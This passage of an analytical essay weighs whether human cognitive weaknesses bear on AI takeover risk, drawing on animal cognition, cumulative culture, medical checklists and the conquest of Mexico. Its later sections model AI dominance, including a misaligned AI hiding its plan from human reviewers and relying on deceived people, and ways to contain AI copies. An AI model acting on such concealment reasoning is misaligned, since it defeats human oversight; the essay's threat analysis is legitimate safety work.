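Probability matching isn't unique to humans. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a grey parrot called Griffin who had to guess which of two kinds of object a researcher had drawn from a bucket that held three times as many of one kind as the other. At first he mostly named the more common kind, which was the best strategy, but he then drifted towards naming each kind in proportion to its numbers. In *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, Zentall (2021) reviewed his own work with pigeons and found either the human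 ability he was looking for or a bias like the human one.

Nobody has ranked species by how well they handle uncertainty, and such a ranking might not mean much because results depend heavily on the task. The experiments give no sign that any rival species had a general advantage over humans. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that trained pigeons have sorted images of benign and malignant tissue as accurately as experienced pathologists, but this narrow skill has not given pigeons power over people.

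### Did power depend on good intuition about probability?

Humans had dominated other animals for thousands of years before Thomas Bayes's work on probability in the 18th century, so nobody in that time could have used his theorem to solve the medical test problem. Humans therefore did not need quick, correct answers to such problems to become dominant. Since the errors are also real and persist despite education, this is good support for the weak claim.

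The conclusion is narrower than it may seem. Early humans must have judged from experience where game was likely to be and which animals were dangerous, and a species that was very bad at this might not have survived. Word problems barely test that ability. People also rarely had to rely on one quick guess. They could try again, copy someone who had already succeeded, or, much later, use statistics and trial rules to catch intuitive mistakes.

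People could exploit each other's errors about probability, though other species could not. Companies that oversold their prenatal tests benefited when doctors and patients treated a positive result as nearly certain. People could exploit a similar blind spot in an AI system, as they did with the Go programs.

Griffiths points out that what one machine has learned can be copied directly into another. Every new doctor, by contrast, has to learn about base rates from the beginning. If developers fixed a system's errors in probability, they could apply the correction to every copy, and people would lose whatever protection those errors had offered.

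## Knowledge passed from person to person

People judge odds badly and can keep only about four items in mind, so some other ability must have given humans their power over other animals. Several anthropologists think it was learning from one another. A person who copies a technique can improve it slightly and pass it on, and after many generations of this process, called cumulative culture, the group knows things that no member could have worked out alone. If cumulative culture explains human dominance, individual test scores are a poor guide to how that dominance arose.

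### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of the human advantage over apes. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, large brains make people better at every kind of thinking, so even young children should beat apes on all sorts of tests. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, people have special social skills that appear early and let children learn what their group knows, and most other human abilities grow out of that learning. If so, children too young for school should beat apes only on social tests.

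The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Ten of the tasks were physical. In one, the participant had to keep track of a reward while the cup hiding it changed places with other cups. The other six were social, such as watching someone solve a problem and then trying it, or working out from a person's failed attempts what they meant to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

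| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

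Chimpanzees and children tied on physical tasks on average, but they differed widely on some of them. When a reward lay out of reach and a stick was at hand, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees used the stick to get it, compared with 23 per cent of the children. The children were better at inferring a hidden reward from a rattle, by 85 per cent to 61. Because the children also did well on other tasks about hidden causes, Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human ability may be wider than social skill. It may be an unusual ability to understand causes people cannot see, including other people's thoughts.

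About two thirds of the children's social lead over the chimpanzees comes from learning by demonstration, which the researchers tested with only three trials per participant. The children scored 86 per cent and the chimpanzees 10 per cent, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance with more than a hundred children and a hundred chimpanzees. But the result depends heavily on whether those three problems were a fair test of an ape's ability to learn from others.

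The tie is also between human toddlers and much older apes. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. Human adults would do far better than toddlers on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues attribute much of that later improvement to culture, but children's brains also mature, and testing at a single age cannot separate the two effects.

### Whether the tests were fair

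The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that using human testers put the apes at a disadvantage. Each child watched an adult of its own species with a parent in the room, while each ape had to copy a member of another species and interpret its gestures and gaze.

Herrmann and colleagues discussed this worry in their paper. In earlier studies using the same social tasks, they found no evidence that apes did better with a partner of their own species. They also measured how each participant reacted to unfamiliar people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and an ape's boldness was unrelated to its social score. This is good evidence against the suggestion that the apes were nervous, but an ape can be relaxed around a person and still learn less from them than from another ape.

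Their own example of dogs can support de Waal's side. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. People have bred dogs to live with humans, so the social tasks may partly measure how well an animal attends to people. Dogs also show that this kind of social skill does not bring dominance by itself.

Later researchers gave the tests to other animals. For *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes. The monkeys' results were largely similar to the apes'. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and in none of the social tasks. For *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tasks for beaks and tested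 eight ravens that the experimenters had raised by hand. The ravens performed much like adult apes on everything except the spatial tasks, and had most of their skills by four months of age.

These results could mean that monkeys, ravens and apes are about equally clever and that only humans moved ahead socially, or that the tests are too coarse to distinguish most animals. Schmitt and colleagues point out that Herrmann's team designed the tasks to detect human skills, so they may underestimate other primates and hide differences between species. If the tests cannot separate a macaque from a chimpanzee on most tasks, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two think equally well about the physical world. The children's lead in learning from a demonstration is harder to dismiss, because no other species has come close to it on these tests.

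### What Burke and Wills did not know

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases in which intelligent, well-equipped people died in places where others had lived for thousands of years. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) begins with Robert Burke and William Wills, who tried to cross Australia from south to north.

The Burke and Wills expedition left Melbourne in August 1860 and was one of the most expensive in Australian history, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. Burke and Wills, with John King and Charles Gray, set out from a depot at Cooper Creek in December and got close to the north coast in February 1861. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on 21 April, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left.

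The explorers found a buried store with about a month's food and headed for a remote cattle station, but their supplies ran out again. They tried and failed to trap birds and rats. The local Yandruwandha people caught plenty of fish in the creek the explorers were following, but the explorers could not work out how to catch any. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers then began to gather nardoo themselves.

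Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the nutrients in food. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash. Each step made the food less toxic, as the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* explains. The treatment still removed only part of the danger. The Yandruwandha also got the vitamins they needed from a very varied diet, according to *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* by the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens.

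Accounts differ on what the explorers did wrong. The National Museum of Australia says they ate the plant raw, Henrich and McElreath say they lived on nardoo bread, and State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says they copied the cakes but did not know that the seed needed soaking. In each version, they had seen that nardoo was food but had missed the treatment that made it safe. They ate until they were full but grew steadily weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness. He and Burke died around the end of June from malnutrition made worse by beriberi, a disease caused by vitamin B1 deficiency. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed and sheltered him until a search party arrived in September.

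The men could not have worked out what was wrong from what they could observe. The harm built up over weeks, the food satisfied their hunger, and nobody in 1861, including the Yandruwandha, had heard of vitamins. As Henrich and McElreath stress, people often follow inherited rules of this kind with little or no idea why they work.

The story illustrates Henrich's view but supports less than he sometimes concludes from it. He chose cases in which explorers died, and these men had other problems. Burke had no experience of exploration, all three were exhausted before they began to forage, and they missed their support party by a few hours. They could have learned the method from the Yandruwandha, who lived nearby, but they met their offers of help with suspicion and sometimes hostility. This still fits Henrich's view well. King had the same kind of brain as his companions, and he survived because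 a group that knew how to eat in that country looked after him.

### A wheel that improved by copying

If people can use a method without understanding it, perhaps a group can also improve one without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019. Osiurak's *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes their experiment and disputes their interpretation of it.

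French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards the hub or away from it. Each student had five tries, and the next student saw the last two settings and their speeds. Five students formed a chain, which stood for five generations.

In the 14 chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the first students' final wheels averaged about 124 metres an hour and the fifth students' about 146. The highest possible speed was about 154. After their tries, the students took a ten-question test of their understanding, in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

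In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and where its centre of mass lay. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor came to understand it better and the other worse, apparently because the theory narrowed what they tried.

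Individual thinking still played a part. Derex and colleagues accept that the students' good hunches about where to put the weights sped up the improvement. A two-factor wheel is also far simpler than a bow or a method for detoxifying a fern. Derex and colleagues therefore consider their test cautious, since people were more likely to understand the wheel than most real technology.

### The case for individual reasoning

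Osiurak and his colleagues believe that this experiment underestimated the students' understanding. Each question offered a third answer, that the two wheels would be equally fast, which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be correct equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time, which would have lowered their scores whatever they knew. Osiurak's team built a copy of the wheel, used longer tests without that option, and reported that understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster. Osiurak concludes that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, matters a great deal for the growth of technology.

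The new result weakens the claim that understanding did not improve, but it does not establish that understanding made the wheels faster. Students who start with a good wheel may instead learn from it how wheels work. Derex and colleagues reply that they never denied that reasoning plays a role, and claimed only that a technology can improve without people understanding it better. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) shows that researchers still disagree about whether people must understand causes to develop complex technology.

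Scientists who trace human success to the individual brain pose a broader challenge. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* reports on a paper by the psychologist Jessica Cantlon and a colleague, who argue that humans can handle more information than other animals in language, problem-solving and social life, and that small increases in processing power are enough to explain large differences in intelligence. By contrast, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, criticise what they call the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that human creativity comes from the raw power of individual minds.

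The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lind and colleagues' work with bonobos suggested that an animal with a poor memory for order might never develop language, however many companions it had. Some individual ability must come first, because chimpanzees also live in groups and learn a little from one another, yet they have not built up knowledge as people have. But individual ability cannot explain why Burke starved in a place where the Yandruwandha could feed themselves. A reasonable conclusion is that human brains made cumulative culture possible, and that the knowledge it produced then accounted for most of the difference in power.

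### Why copying alone is not enough

Copying spares people the effort of finding things out for themselves, but the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a model to show that this does not make a population better off. In the model, which Henrich and McElreath describe, everyone either learns from experience or copies someone else, and the environment changes from time to time.

Let p be the share of copiers in the population. People who learn for themselves have the same fitness, or success in surviving and reproducing, whatever the others do. Call it w_L. The fitness of copiers, w_S, is high when they are rare, because most of the people around them have checked what works. As copiers spread, more of them copy other copiers, whose methods may be out of date, so w_S falls. Natural selection favours copying until the two are equal. The average fitness of the population is then:

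p × w_S + (1 − p) × w_L = w_L

Average fitness is then exactly what it would have been with no copiers. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson later found that copying can raise average fitness if it makes it easier for people to learn for themselves, or if it lets knowledge build up beyond what anyone could learn alone in a lifetime. Henrich and McElreath think the second effect is much larger. It requires people to copy accurately and then try improvements of their own.

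Accurate copying seems to matter more than inventiveness. The Conversation's *These amazing creative animals show why humans are the most innovative species* describes mathematical work in which a species that copies badly keeps losing its inventions, however many it makes. With very accurate copying, even a modest rate of invention soon produces a large stock of technology. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reports that knowledge was more likely to build up in laboratory groups that could use teaching or language, and in groups that were larger or only partly connected. People in a partly connected group do not all see the same solutions, which probably preserves different ideas long enough for someone to combine them.

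### The wrong thing to compare

Human populations, not individuals, came to dominate the other animals, using knowledge built up over many lifetimes. A group can make up for many of its members' weaknesses. Someone who forgets a method can ask another person, and later societies added formal organisations and rules. The inference from human weakness to AI danger, however, starts with a list of things that individuals do badly. A person's score on a memory or probability test is weak evidence of the population's strength, and comparing it with one AI model's score does little to predict which side would win a conflict.

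The weak claim survives this change, because a population can become dominant although each of its members has serious weaknesses.

The human case gives less support to the strong claim, which holds only if the gaps in AI systems resemble weaknesses that did not prevent human dominance. Those weaknesses included a small working memory and poor intuitions about probability. Humans were not weak at learning from one another, and their power seems to have depended most on that ability. On Herrmann and colleagues' test of it, toddlers scored 86 per cent and chimpanzees 10 per cent. The human case therefore gives no reason to think that an agent could become dominant if it were bad at building up knowledge.

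Cumulative culture also took a long time to produce much power. A participant in the online discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that our species is about 200,000 years old, while farming goes back only about 12,000 years and writing about 5,000. Another replies that people were already far ahead of chimpanzees before farming, because hunter-gatherers depended on complicated inherited ways of preparing foods such as nardoo. Either way, early humans had the brains for dominance long before they had anything like their present control over other species.

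### Why AI weaknesses might matter less

An AI model does not have to repeat that long build-up. Its training starts from a large part of what people have written, far more than anyone could read. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses the term "culture overhang" for the human knowledge that was already on the internet, ready for AI to absorb. The commenter doubts that modern code and computing power would have achieved much in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from.

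AI systems may also pass on knowledge better than people can. In *How Smart Are Humans?*, Skalse suggests that humans may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps one and a half times as intelligent, and that language explains most of the difference in what they have achieved. Since a species can gain language only once, AI might then end up well ahead of people without becoming incomprehensibly intelligent. Skalse offers this as speculation, and the evidence is thin. It includes reports of children who grew up without human company, but the best-known of these children, Genie, also suffered severe abuse, as Skalse acknowledges in the discussion below the post.

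A commenter responded that if humans owe their power to passing on knowledge, AI should have a much greater advantage, because it can do this far better. A student may study for years without matching an outstanding teacher, whereas a copy of an AI system immediately has all of the original's abilities. Humans may also have only a primitive version of the ability, since they began building civilisations about as soon as they could. Skalse largely agreed, and sees no plausible scenario in which unrestrained AI systems would not end up with most of the power on Earth.

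On this reading, many capability gaps offer little protection against AI dominance. A group of AI systems could work around each member's weaknesses, as human groups do, and a solution found by one could soon reach the rest. Copies of a model start out identical, but what one learns during a task stays with that copy unless it leaves notes for the others or developers use its experience to train the next version. Both methods are still much quicker than teaching a new generation of people.

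### Why they might matter more

The opposite reading starts from the fact that human knowledge came from many people, who lived in different places and tried different things. A thousand copies of one model have learned from the same data in the same way, so they are likely to produce similar ideas and make the same errors. The laboratory groups that built up knowledge best were large or partly separated, and a set of copies might be large but have little variety.

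Rogers's model makes this worry more precise. Copiers do well only while others keep checking what works, so AI systems that learn mainly from one another could fail to keep up with a changing world. The wheel experiment also shows that a partial theory can narrow the search of everyone who inherits it. Neither result comes from AI systems, and developers could reduce both problems by giving copies of an AI system different tasks and training, or by combining models from several companies. Rogers's pessimistic result would also not apply to copies that learn for themselves by running their own experiments.

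The written record has gaps too. In 1861, the Yandruwandha knew how to make nardoo safe to eat, but the method was not written down, so no library in Melbourne would have helped Burke. A model trained on text may not learn skills that people have never written down. Such gaps could matter in a takeover, which would involve situations that nobody had described in advance. How long these gaps last depends on whether AI systems can experiment in the world and record the results.

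The first reading seems stronger for gaps in knowledge, which one copy can fill for all the others. The second is more convincing for gaps in judgement that every copy shares, because then no copy in the group can notice the mistake. Counting a model's errors on a test cannot show which kind of gap caused them. A better test would give a group of copies a long task and check whether they corrected their errors or passed them on.

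If AI systems gain power mainly by working together, people may have some ways to limit that power. The commenter who debated this with Skalse doubted that it would help much, because a group of AI systems much smarter than any human group would be about as hard to supervise or contain as a single very intelligent system. Skalse broadly agreed but said important details would differ. People could stop copies from interacting freely and still get useful work from each one, and they could make each system safe before letting it join the others. They might also control the memory and computing power the group depends on. Keeping the copies apart would work only while people chose to do it, and a company that sells their work has good reason to let them cooperate.

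## Institutions that correct individual error

The Yandruwandha made nardoo safe without knowing what was wrong with it. Many later safeguards are more deliberate. People notice that they keep making a certain mistake and set up a procedure to catch it. Researchers have measured how well this works for a logic puzzle, medical trials and surgery, and the results range from a large improvement to no clear improvement.

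### Solving a puzzle in a group

In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966, four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides might show A, K, 4 and 7. Someone claims that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Participants pick the cards they must turn over to test the claim.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so the answer is A and 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows anything behind an even number. Many people still choose A and 4, or A alone, because they look for cards that could fit the rule and overlook that the 7 could break it. *Reasoning as a social competence* puts the success rate at about 10 per cent and notes that psychologists have offered many explanations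 for it.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 college students, some working alone and the rest in groups of five or six. Nine per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75 per cent).

Perhaps each successful group simply contained one person who knew the answer and told the others. If 9 per cent of students can solve the task alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is:

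1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

The chance that a group of six includes someone who would find the answer alone is about 43 per cent. The groups succeeded much more often than that, so some of them probably found an answer that no member would have found alone. Twenty groups are too few to say how often this happened.

Discussion helps because a person who wants to turn over the 4 has to give the others a reason. Someone may then ask what it would mean if the 7 had an A on its back. Few people think of that question, but anyone who hears it can see within seconds that it matters, so only one member of the group has to notice the error.

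Voting would have made things worse, because if five people each have a 9 per cent chance of being right and vote without talking, a majority picks the correct cards less than 1 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general rule in the 18th century. When voters judge independently, a larger group is more reliable if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. A group can therefore amplify an error that most of its members share. Discussion avoids this only if somebody raises the objection and the others can recognise that it is correct, which is much harder in politics or strategy than in a card puzzle.

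The members don't have to cooperate, however. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* describes experiments that replaced discussion of Wason's task with competitive auctions. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary groups and could apply what they learned to new problems. The proposed explanation is that the auctions pooled what different people knew and gave them feedback through their winnings and losses.

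### Declaring the goal of a medical trial

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Researchers who hope the drug works may be tempted to treat whichever result looks best as the one that mattered all along, and they can do this without meaning to deceive anyone.

By the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one of them shows a benefit is:

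1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the true figure would usually be lower, but choosing freely among them still makes false successes much more common.

The remedy is to make researchers publicly name their main outcome before they report results. A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry for this purpose. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

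Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, those 12 trials might have counted as successes.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a new treatment with an effective old one, which would have made success harder: 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo. Companies contributed money or drugs to nearly all of the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. The earlier trials may have had easier targets: ten of their 17 successes concerned measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, whereas most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that counted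 such events, the success rate still fell from roughly 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

Registration is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the fall. Ordinary heart care improved over the same period, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. About half of the later trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law, so their teams must have registered them partway through. Kaplan and Irvin say that their comparison cannot show cause and effect.

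Registration is a practical check because anyone can compare a published paper with its registry entry in a few minutes, whereas each of these trials cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers also have a strong reason to comply, because many major journals began to refuse unregistered trials soon after 2001. However, researchers may declare the wrong outcome and then get little credit for a real benefit on a different one. Registration limits the effect of biased judgement, but it does not make anyone better at judging evidence.

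### A checklist for surgery

Surgical teams know that many patients need antibiotics before the first cut and that someone must count the sponges at the end. They sometimes forget, which is unsurprising in people who can hold only about four items in mind, or each person assumes that a colleague has done it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

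In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Introducing the checklist took each hospital between a week and a month and cost little.

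The study had no comparison group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, including antibiotics and sponge counts, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent even though the share was already 94 per cent and did not change. The checklist may have helped there by getting team members to talk to each other, or something unrelated may have changed.

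A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), found a much smaller effect. It compared operations at 101 hospitals, more than 200,000 in all, in the three months before the checklist and the three months after it. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

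The margin of error in the Ontario result runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so the checklist may still have helped. If the small difference in death rates was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the result rules out anything close to the near-halving of the death rate at the eight hospitals.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist may explain part of the difference. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local leader, support from its managers, and training from the researchers. Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist as the health ministry prepared to publish how often each one used it, and nobody required them to train their teams. South Carolina's twelve-step programme was slower and voluntary. Deaths after surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent at the 14 hospitals that completed it, and rose from 3.5 to 3.71 per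 cent at the other 44, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. However, hospitals that volunteer for and finish such a programme may be better run to begin with.

Randomised trials have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two such trials. In an Indian trial with 700 patients, the checklist reduced deaths but not the overall rate of complications. A Norwegian trial with 4,475 patients found fewer complications with the checklist. However, the researchers left out the quarter of operations in which staff were supposed to use the checklist but did not, and those may well have been the difficult ones.

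On balance, the checklist probably saves lives where teams use it properly. Ordering hospitals to use it seems to achieve much less.

### A failure that the staff knew about

After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals always reported using the surgical safety checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario, between January and August 2011 for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014). Most, however, said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. One Ontario surgeon said, "No one goes through the whole list of every single item". Another said that nurses tended to mark it complete because a manager would otherwise ask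 why the operation had gone ahead.

Operating room staff therefore knew that teams were skipping checks while the official figures were close to perfect. Their accounts suggest why the problem was not corrected. Staff who skipped items usually faced no consequences, some nurses felt too intimidated to challenge a surgeon, and many staff doubted that the checklist worked. A form with every box ticked also kept managers satisfied. Only about one in 18 of the people Gagliardi and colleagues invited took part, so the interviews cannot show how common it was to skip checks.

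*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with film of the same operations. According to the records, staff had completed 89 per cent of the checklist items, but the film showed that they had completed 47 per cent. The team skipped the final round of checks altogether in nine operations, but the records showed it missing in only about three. The observers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed silent checks.

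The gap was just as wide in a Belgian hospital. In *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) studied the checks before the first cut in 212 blood vessel procedures. Staff reported completing 95.5 per cent of the items, but film of the procedures showed that they completed 46.8 per cent. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the checks or carry them out thoroughly. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that the person who reports on the checklist usually belongs to the team that is supposed to use it, and may feel pressure to report good results.

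The hospitals had given their surgical teams a checklist but had no reliable way to verify that the teams used it properly. Teams still forgot steps, but the hospitals' own figures now made the problem look solved. Nobody knows how many patients this harmed. It could also explain some of the disappointing result in Ontario, because a checklist that staff tick without reading cannot prevent many mistakes.

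### What the remedies depend on

A remedy of this kind works only if someone notices the error, checking takes less effort than the task, and people keep to the rule. Noticing is the hard part of Wason's puzzle, because hardly anyone thinks of the 7 unprompted. Surgical teams know what they might forget and can check it in seconds, but they stop doing so. Trial registration is more durable because journal editors enforce it on researchers. An editor loses little by rejecting an unregistered trial, whereas a nurse who stops a senior surgeon may suffer for it.

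Somebody also has to recognize in advance that people make the mistake repeatedly. A registry makes sense only to people who accept that experts can fool themselves, and a checklist only to those who accept that skilled surgeons forget simple things. People have long been learning such lessons about themselves. By the 14th century, merchants in Italian cities were using double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction twice so that an error in one entry shows up as a mismatch.

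People limited the damage from their biases through centuries of work, which was possible because they recognised some of their own errors. Biases still do damage where nobody has built a safeguard or where people ignore it, as with the doctors who misjudged test results. The errors people never recognised went uncorrected, and researchers cannot count them by studying successful remedies.

These formal remedies came far too late to explain why humans dominate other animals. They matter more for the power of modern institutions. A hospital, a bank or an army relies on thousands of fallible people, and without checks their mistakes would accumulate. The achievements of such institutions depend partly on these remedies, so they do not show what an agent with the same errors and no remedies could achieve.

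AI systems can also have outside help, and some of it may suit them better than it suits people. Software can block a process until a step is complete, even if a senior colleague wants to skip it. When there is an easy and reliable test, such as a computer check of a mathematical proof, a system can make many mistakes and still deliver a correct result. But if copies of one model share a blind spot, a vote among them would not correct it, just as a vote among Wason's students would not have corrected theirs.

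A misaligned AI system could not rely on human correction as freely as a surgeon can. The surgeon and the nurse both want the patient to live, so the surgeon can welcome being corrected. An AI system secretly working towards power could ask people to check its code or its chemistry, but it could not show them the whole plan, because the review that would catch its mistakes would also reveal its aim. To check the plan, it would have to rely on its own judgement, on other AI systems, or on people it had deceived or won over. A gap in planning or in judging people would therefore protect humans more than a gap in a skill that the system could openly get help with.

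## The Spanish conquest of Mexico

An agent that lacks an ability can sometimes get it from the people it is about to rule. Between 1519 and 1521, a few hundred Spaniards helped bring down the Aztec empire, although they could not speak the local languages or reliably feed themselves. People from the region supplied most of what they lacked. The Aztecs could study the invaders, make plans and attack their weak points, which gorillas could not do to early humans. In this respect, the conquest is a closer parallel to a conflict between humans and AI than the rise of humans over other animals is. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the conquest to argue that even a small AI force might take over the world.

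### Two years of war

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He was defying the governor of Cuba, so he could not count on supplies or rescue. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and may have had more than 200,000 inhabitants.

The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Aztecs ruled indirectly. They taxed the cities they conquered but left them to run their own politics, religion and trade. The state of Tlaxcala had stayed out of the empire through decades of conflict. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards too, in September 1519, before joining them.

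Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, let Cortés into the capital. Cortés took him captive and gave orders through him for some months. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with part of his army, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and won over most of Narváez's men. While he was away, the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred unarmed Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned with his enlarged army, and the Aztecs besieged the whole force.

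On the night of 30 June 1520, the Spaniards tried to slip out of the city. Aztec warriors were waiting and killed half of them and thousands of their Indigenous allies, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, where they were at their hosts' mercy. Spanish chroniclers report that Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards and that one Tlaxcalan commander wanted to accept. The other leaders refused and gave the Spaniards food and shelter.

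Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan later that year and killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor. Meanwhile, Cortés and the Tlaxcalans conquered or won over one Aztec-controlled city after another. According to Kokotajlo, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs in the final siege. In *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, Luis puts the number of Spaniards at a few thousand by the end. The city surrendered on 13 August 1521, after 75 days.

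### What the Spaniards had and what they lacked

Spanish swords were longer and less brittle than Aztec obsidian blades. Aztec soldiers had never faced cavalry, and they tried to take captives for sacrifice while the Spaniards fought to kill. Guns mattered less, because they took about two minutes to reload. The Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for more than 25 years, so they had far more experience of such encounters than the Aztecs did.

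At first Cortés could not talk to anyone in central Mexico. Malintzin, a young woman whom a Maya community had given to the Spaniards as a slave, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. She translated Nahuatl into Maya, and Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck and lived among the Maya for years, translated the Maya into Spanish until she learned Spanish herself. Spanish chroniclers credit her with advice as well as translation, including a warning about an ambush in the city of Cholula, though historians dispute whether anyone had planned one.

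Malintzin had little choice about interpreting for the Spaniards. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports that the historian Matthew Restall regrets calling interpreters like her involuntary mistresses and now thinks "teenage sex slave" would have been more accurate. The Spaniards also used enslaved Africans and Caribbean islanders as porters and labourers. The people who made up for the Spaniards' weaknesses included captives as well as allies with their own aims.

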